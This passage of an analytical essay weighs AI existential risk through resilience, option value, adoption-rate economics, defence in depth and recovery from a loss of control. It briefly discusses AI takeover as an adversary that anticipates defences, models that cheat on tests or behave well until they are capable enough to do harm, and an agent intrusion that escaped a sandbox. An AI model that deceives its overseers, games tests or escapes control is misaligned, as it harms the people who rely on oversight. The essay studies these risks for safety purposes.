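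In the worst case, everyone is dead or the survivors have lost the ability to rebuild. Engineering resilience fails because no system remains to return to its earlier state. Ecological resilience fails because the disturbance has exceeded what the system could absorb, and nobody is left who can respond. People can still manage a lake after it turns murky, and they can restock a river that has lost its salmon with fish from another river, but humanity has no outside manager and no second population.

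A claim that a failure would allow no second attempt needs more evidence than a claim of disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument that AI could cause extinction must explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. They also distinguish recovery from restoration. A society can recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies, as long as it keeps enough capacity for a viable human future. That standard is much closer to ecological resilience than to engineering resilience.

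### Why trial and error can't govern existential risk

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. It contrasted such terminal outcomes with endurable ones, which may be terrible but which people can recover from or learn to live with.

His argument starts from how people learned to handle danger. Epidemics, wars, industrial accidents and car crashes have happened many times, and enough people survived each one to change the rules, the equipment or their own habits before the next. An existential catastrophe can happen only once and leaves nobody able to use the lesson. People therefore can't rely on seeing what happens, limiting the damage and improving their precautions. They have to foresee the danger, act while it is still hypothetical and accept the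 losses, which may include giving up something that would have been safe.

One of Bostrom's examples is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people feared that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, because people have to base decisions on what they know at the time. The physicists could not test the idea by experiment, so they had to rely on calculation.

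Bostrom also points out that the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given such a mistake is one in a hundred, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. The bomb's designers at least had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a highly capable model would do.

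Although a final catastrophe allows no second attempt, its causes may show up earlier in smaller failures. OpenAI learned a good deal about its supervision of agents from the intrusion at Hugging Face, which did modest harm. Such lessons help prevent a catastrophe only to the extent that the small failures resemble it. Both weak and strong models visibly cheat on tests, so developers can study cheating by trial and error. But a model that behaved well until it was capable enough to succeed at something worse would produce no small failures of that kind to study. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong against waiting for serious harm before acting, but much weaker against experiments whose worst result people could survive.

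Acting early also has dangers. Bostrom warns that people could use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk overall. A body powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also lock in its own rule.

Because people don't yet know what the best future would be, he thinks they should preserve their ability to choose well later rather than try to keep the world as it is. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could hover for a while by burning less fuel but would then fall, so the safer course is to burn fuel faster and reach space.

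### The value of waiting

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea with a piece of land that its owner can either preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development can't be undone, so the owner has a choice in the second period only if they preserve the land in the first. If the owner will know more by then, preserving the land has an extra value, because the owner can use that knowledge to decide. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, the name Arrow and Fisher gave it.

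The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose a release earns society 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, which would cause an irreversible loss of 150 at the end of the first period and prevent further gains. The table gives the average result of each policy.

| Policy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release fully now | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 4 |
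| Release fully now, if people could withdraw the model before the loss | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |
| Wait one period, if research reveals the flaw | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period, if only use reveals the flaw | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Release to 10% of users now, if harm scales with size | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 | 8.5 |
| Release to 10% of users now, if one copy is enough for the whole loss | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 | −5 |

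Being unable to withdraw the model lowers the value of a full release by 15, from 19 to 4. If research during the first period would reveal any flaw, waiting is worth 9, because the developer can then release the model in the nine cases out of ten in which it is safe and hold it back in the other. Someone who ignored this chance to learn would compare a full release only with never releasing, which is worth 0, and would go ahead.

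If the flaw shows up only in use, a developer who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Releasing then would earn 10 but lose 15 on average, so it would be better not to release at all. As Fisher says, postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns in the meantime.

In the example where research works, the quasi-option value is 9, the amount by which someone who ignored future research would undervalue waiting. The net advantage of waiting over releasing is only 5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* to correct an economist who had confused these two quantities. Quasi-option value can't be negative, but the net advantage of waiting can be. If the release earned more than 15 in the first period, releasing at once would be better, even though it would be irreversible. The net advantage is also the most the developer should pay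 for research, which is 5 here because the alternative is a release worth 4.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguished "dependent" learning, which requires going ahead with a project, from "independent" learning, which does not. An oil company may have to drill to discover whether a field is worth exploiting, whereas biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. They thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental harm. Both kinds apply to AI. Before a model is released, testers can ask it for help with a pathogen, but nobody can test in advance what ten years of use will do to doctors' skills.

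The small trial's value of 8.5, close to the 9 for research, assumes that the trial is certain to reveal the flaw. If a trial with a tenth of the users instead has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that exists, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 9.1 per cent. A full release in the second period would then be worth 10 − 0.091 × 150, or about −3.6, so the developer would still have to hold the model back. A clean trial would justify a full release only if the trial had at least a 36 per cent chance of catching a real flaw.

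When a single copy can cause the entire loss, as with a leaked recipe for a weapon, the trial is the worst policy in the table because it runs the full risk for a tenth of the first period's gains. Staged release protects users well against faults such as flattery, but it gives no protection here. Of the policies in the table, only research before any copy is released does better than a full release.

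The conclusions also depend on the assumed loss of 150. With that loss, a full release is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is below 12.5 per cent. With a loss a thousand times greater, the chance would have to be below about one in 7,500. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so for the largest losses the calculation mostly shows how much depends on an unknown number. It remains useful for comparing policies, because waiting for informative research beats releasing at once for any loss above 100.

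### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Two groups of economists have applied this reasoning to the pace of AI adoption and reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they made different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If such a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Society learns by watching time pass, so each year without a disaster lowers people's belief that one is coming. Suppose people start with a 10 per cent belief that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expect it to arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. After ten years without one, their belief should have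 fallen to about 3.9 per cent.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly confident that the technology is safe. The best pace can be very slow for growth rates and risks that Acemoglu and Lensman consider reasonable.

They find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, and when the future gains are very large, a short delay gives up only a small share of them. Early on, faster improvement can instead justify more adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner, but after some point it justifies less.

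Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since a social media company, for example, could profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct both problems. A government that can't set separate taxes can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

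Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it rather than by waiting. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 a period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 50 a period, and that people value the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 20 per cent. But if people can reverse adoption, they should adopt fully even at 30 per cent. On average, they lose 5 in the first period and gain 6.3 after discounting in the second, because by then they know whether to stop.

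When people can't reverse adoption, the best choice is more cautious. With the same numbers and a 20 per cent chance of harm, it is best to adopt halfway in the first period, whereas full adoption would be best if people could reverse it. Full adoption would be sure to reveal any harm but would leave the whole economy stuck with it, while no adoption would reveal nothing.

Both results follow from their assumptions, so the dispute is about which assumption fits a given harm. Gans's case for speed is persuasive for bad advice from a chatbot, which shows up in use and stops when the developer withdraws the model. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay is stronger for help with biological weapons, because testers can look for it before release and nobody could withdraw it from an open-weight model. The hardest case is a harm that appears only in use and can't be reversed. Even then, some early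 adoption is still worthwhile in Gans's model if the chance of harm isn't too high.

That conclusion shouldn't extend to extinction, because learning by use has no value if the danger it reveals kills everyone. Both models contain a planner who survives the disaster and goes on choosing, and both measure damage on the same scale as economic benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that damage and benefits may not trade off this way for existential risk. Gans largely sets aside catastrophic risks and discusses job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats.

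Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that resembles the waiting policy in the table. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting, and then uses the test results to allow or refuse public release. They find that taxes alone don't work, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. Their rule depends on the test being informative and on the sandbox containing the algorithm, which OpenAI's evaluation environment failed to do in July 2026.

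### Prevention, response and resilience

If no single precaution is reliable, people can rely on several. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the defences by when they act. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, and response stops it from reaching a global scale. Resilience, in their narrower use of the word, stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing long-term recovery. Survivors on remote islands or with several years of stored food contribute to it.

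The probability that a given danger causes extinction is then

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. If c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, p is 0.01.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which one is easiest to halve. That may not be the one people can reduce by the most percentage points. Lowering g from 0.5 to 0.4 takes off ten points but cuts p by only a fifth, while lowering e from 0.1 to 0.05 takes off five points and cuts p by half.

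A probability close to 1 is usually hard to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because people could do little between the impact and its worldwide effects, so money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies than on reducing g. Where every layer has a reasonable chance of working, the cheap improvements to any one layer eventually run out, so a large enough budget should cover all of them.

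The formula is correct only if g and e are the chances for a danger that has already got past the earlier defences. Using rates from separate tests instead can cause a large error. Suppose each of three layers lets through 10 per cent of dangers in such tests. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one danger in a thousand getting past all three. But suppose one danger in twenty is of a kind that no layer can stop, and each layer lets through about 5 per cent of the others. Each layer would still let through 10 per cent overall, but about 5 per cent of all dangers would get past all three, fifty times the estimate.

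AI is a likely source of this error, because a system able to defeat its developer's precautions would probably also be better than average at defeating the response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI takeover as an agency risk, in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone. They note that such an opponent may anticipate people's survival plans and counter them, which an asteroid can't do. If e is close to 1 for such a system, the halving rule favours spending on prevention and early response.

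One disaster can also weaken the defences against another, so recovering from the first helps prevent the second. In the deadliest accident in aviation, two airliners collided on a runway at an airport congested with planes diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a second global catastrophe soon after a first might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone.

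### Recovering from a loss of control

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face probably falls outside this definition, since OpenAI stopped its agents and quarantined the model at a bearable cost.

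If recovering from a loss of control is "extremely costly", people and institutions remain who can rebuild, but if it is "impossible", the result is lock-in or human extinction. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University notes that people might survive but be completely marginalised.

Gruetzemacher argues that recovery would have to repair the damage done by people's own emergency measures as well as by the AI system. A few days without digital networks could disrupt supply chains across a region or the world, and a longer loss of power could be worse. He would judge a recovery by how fast it restored essential systems and by whether people could still change course afterwards. A recovery that restarted the power stations but concentrated control in a few hands would be inadequate. Engineering resilience covers only the speed of recovery, and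 the second test guards against a recovery that produces lock-in.

He also expects recovery to be slower and more expensive if people haven't prepared for it. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their work. Food reserves would also be useful after a nuclear war or volcanic winter, so the case for them doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk from AI.

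Gruetzemacher's more ambitious claim is that resilience can turn otherwise irreversible losses of control into ones that are extremely damaging but reversible. He argues that people don't have to be cleverer than the system if their defences depend on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence can't remove. A system that could find every flaw in a power station's software still couldn't reach a manual switch through the network. Closing off routes of attack one by one would force the system to rely on methods with uncertain results, such as persuading people, and that uncertainty might deter it from trying.

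Others believe that such a system would be unmanageable. Gruetzemacher names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that building a superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. A chess beginner can't predict which move a champion will use to win but can predict that the champion will win. In the same way, the argument goes, people who list the ways an AI could overcome them should expect it to use one that isn't on the list.

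The comparison with chess overstates the case, because chess players start with equal pieces. A champion who begins without a queen and both rooks can lose to a fairly ordinary player, and physical limits might put an AI system at a similar disadvantage. But the defence depends on that disadvantage being real. Gruetzemacher concedes that his method needs an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, that his examples have limitations, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the task. The system could still try to persuade people, and someone has to be willing to work the manual switch. Nobody can rehearse the defence properly either, because the opponent would be more capable than any system available for practice.

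Resilience will probably raise the level of ability an AI system would need to make recovery impossible, but it can't guarantee that no system will reach that level. Raising it still helps, because a system that escapes control may be only moderately capable. If the chance of a loss of control is 2 per cent, and preparation lowers the chance that the loss is irreversible from 90 to 60 per cent, the overall risk of an irreversible loss of control falls from 1.8 to 1.2 per cent.

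The gain could disappear if AI developers relied on it, as the salmon fishermen relied on hatcheries. If they took more chances because recovery was more likely, and the probability of a loss of control rose from 2 to 3 per cent, the overall risk would return to 1.8 per cent.
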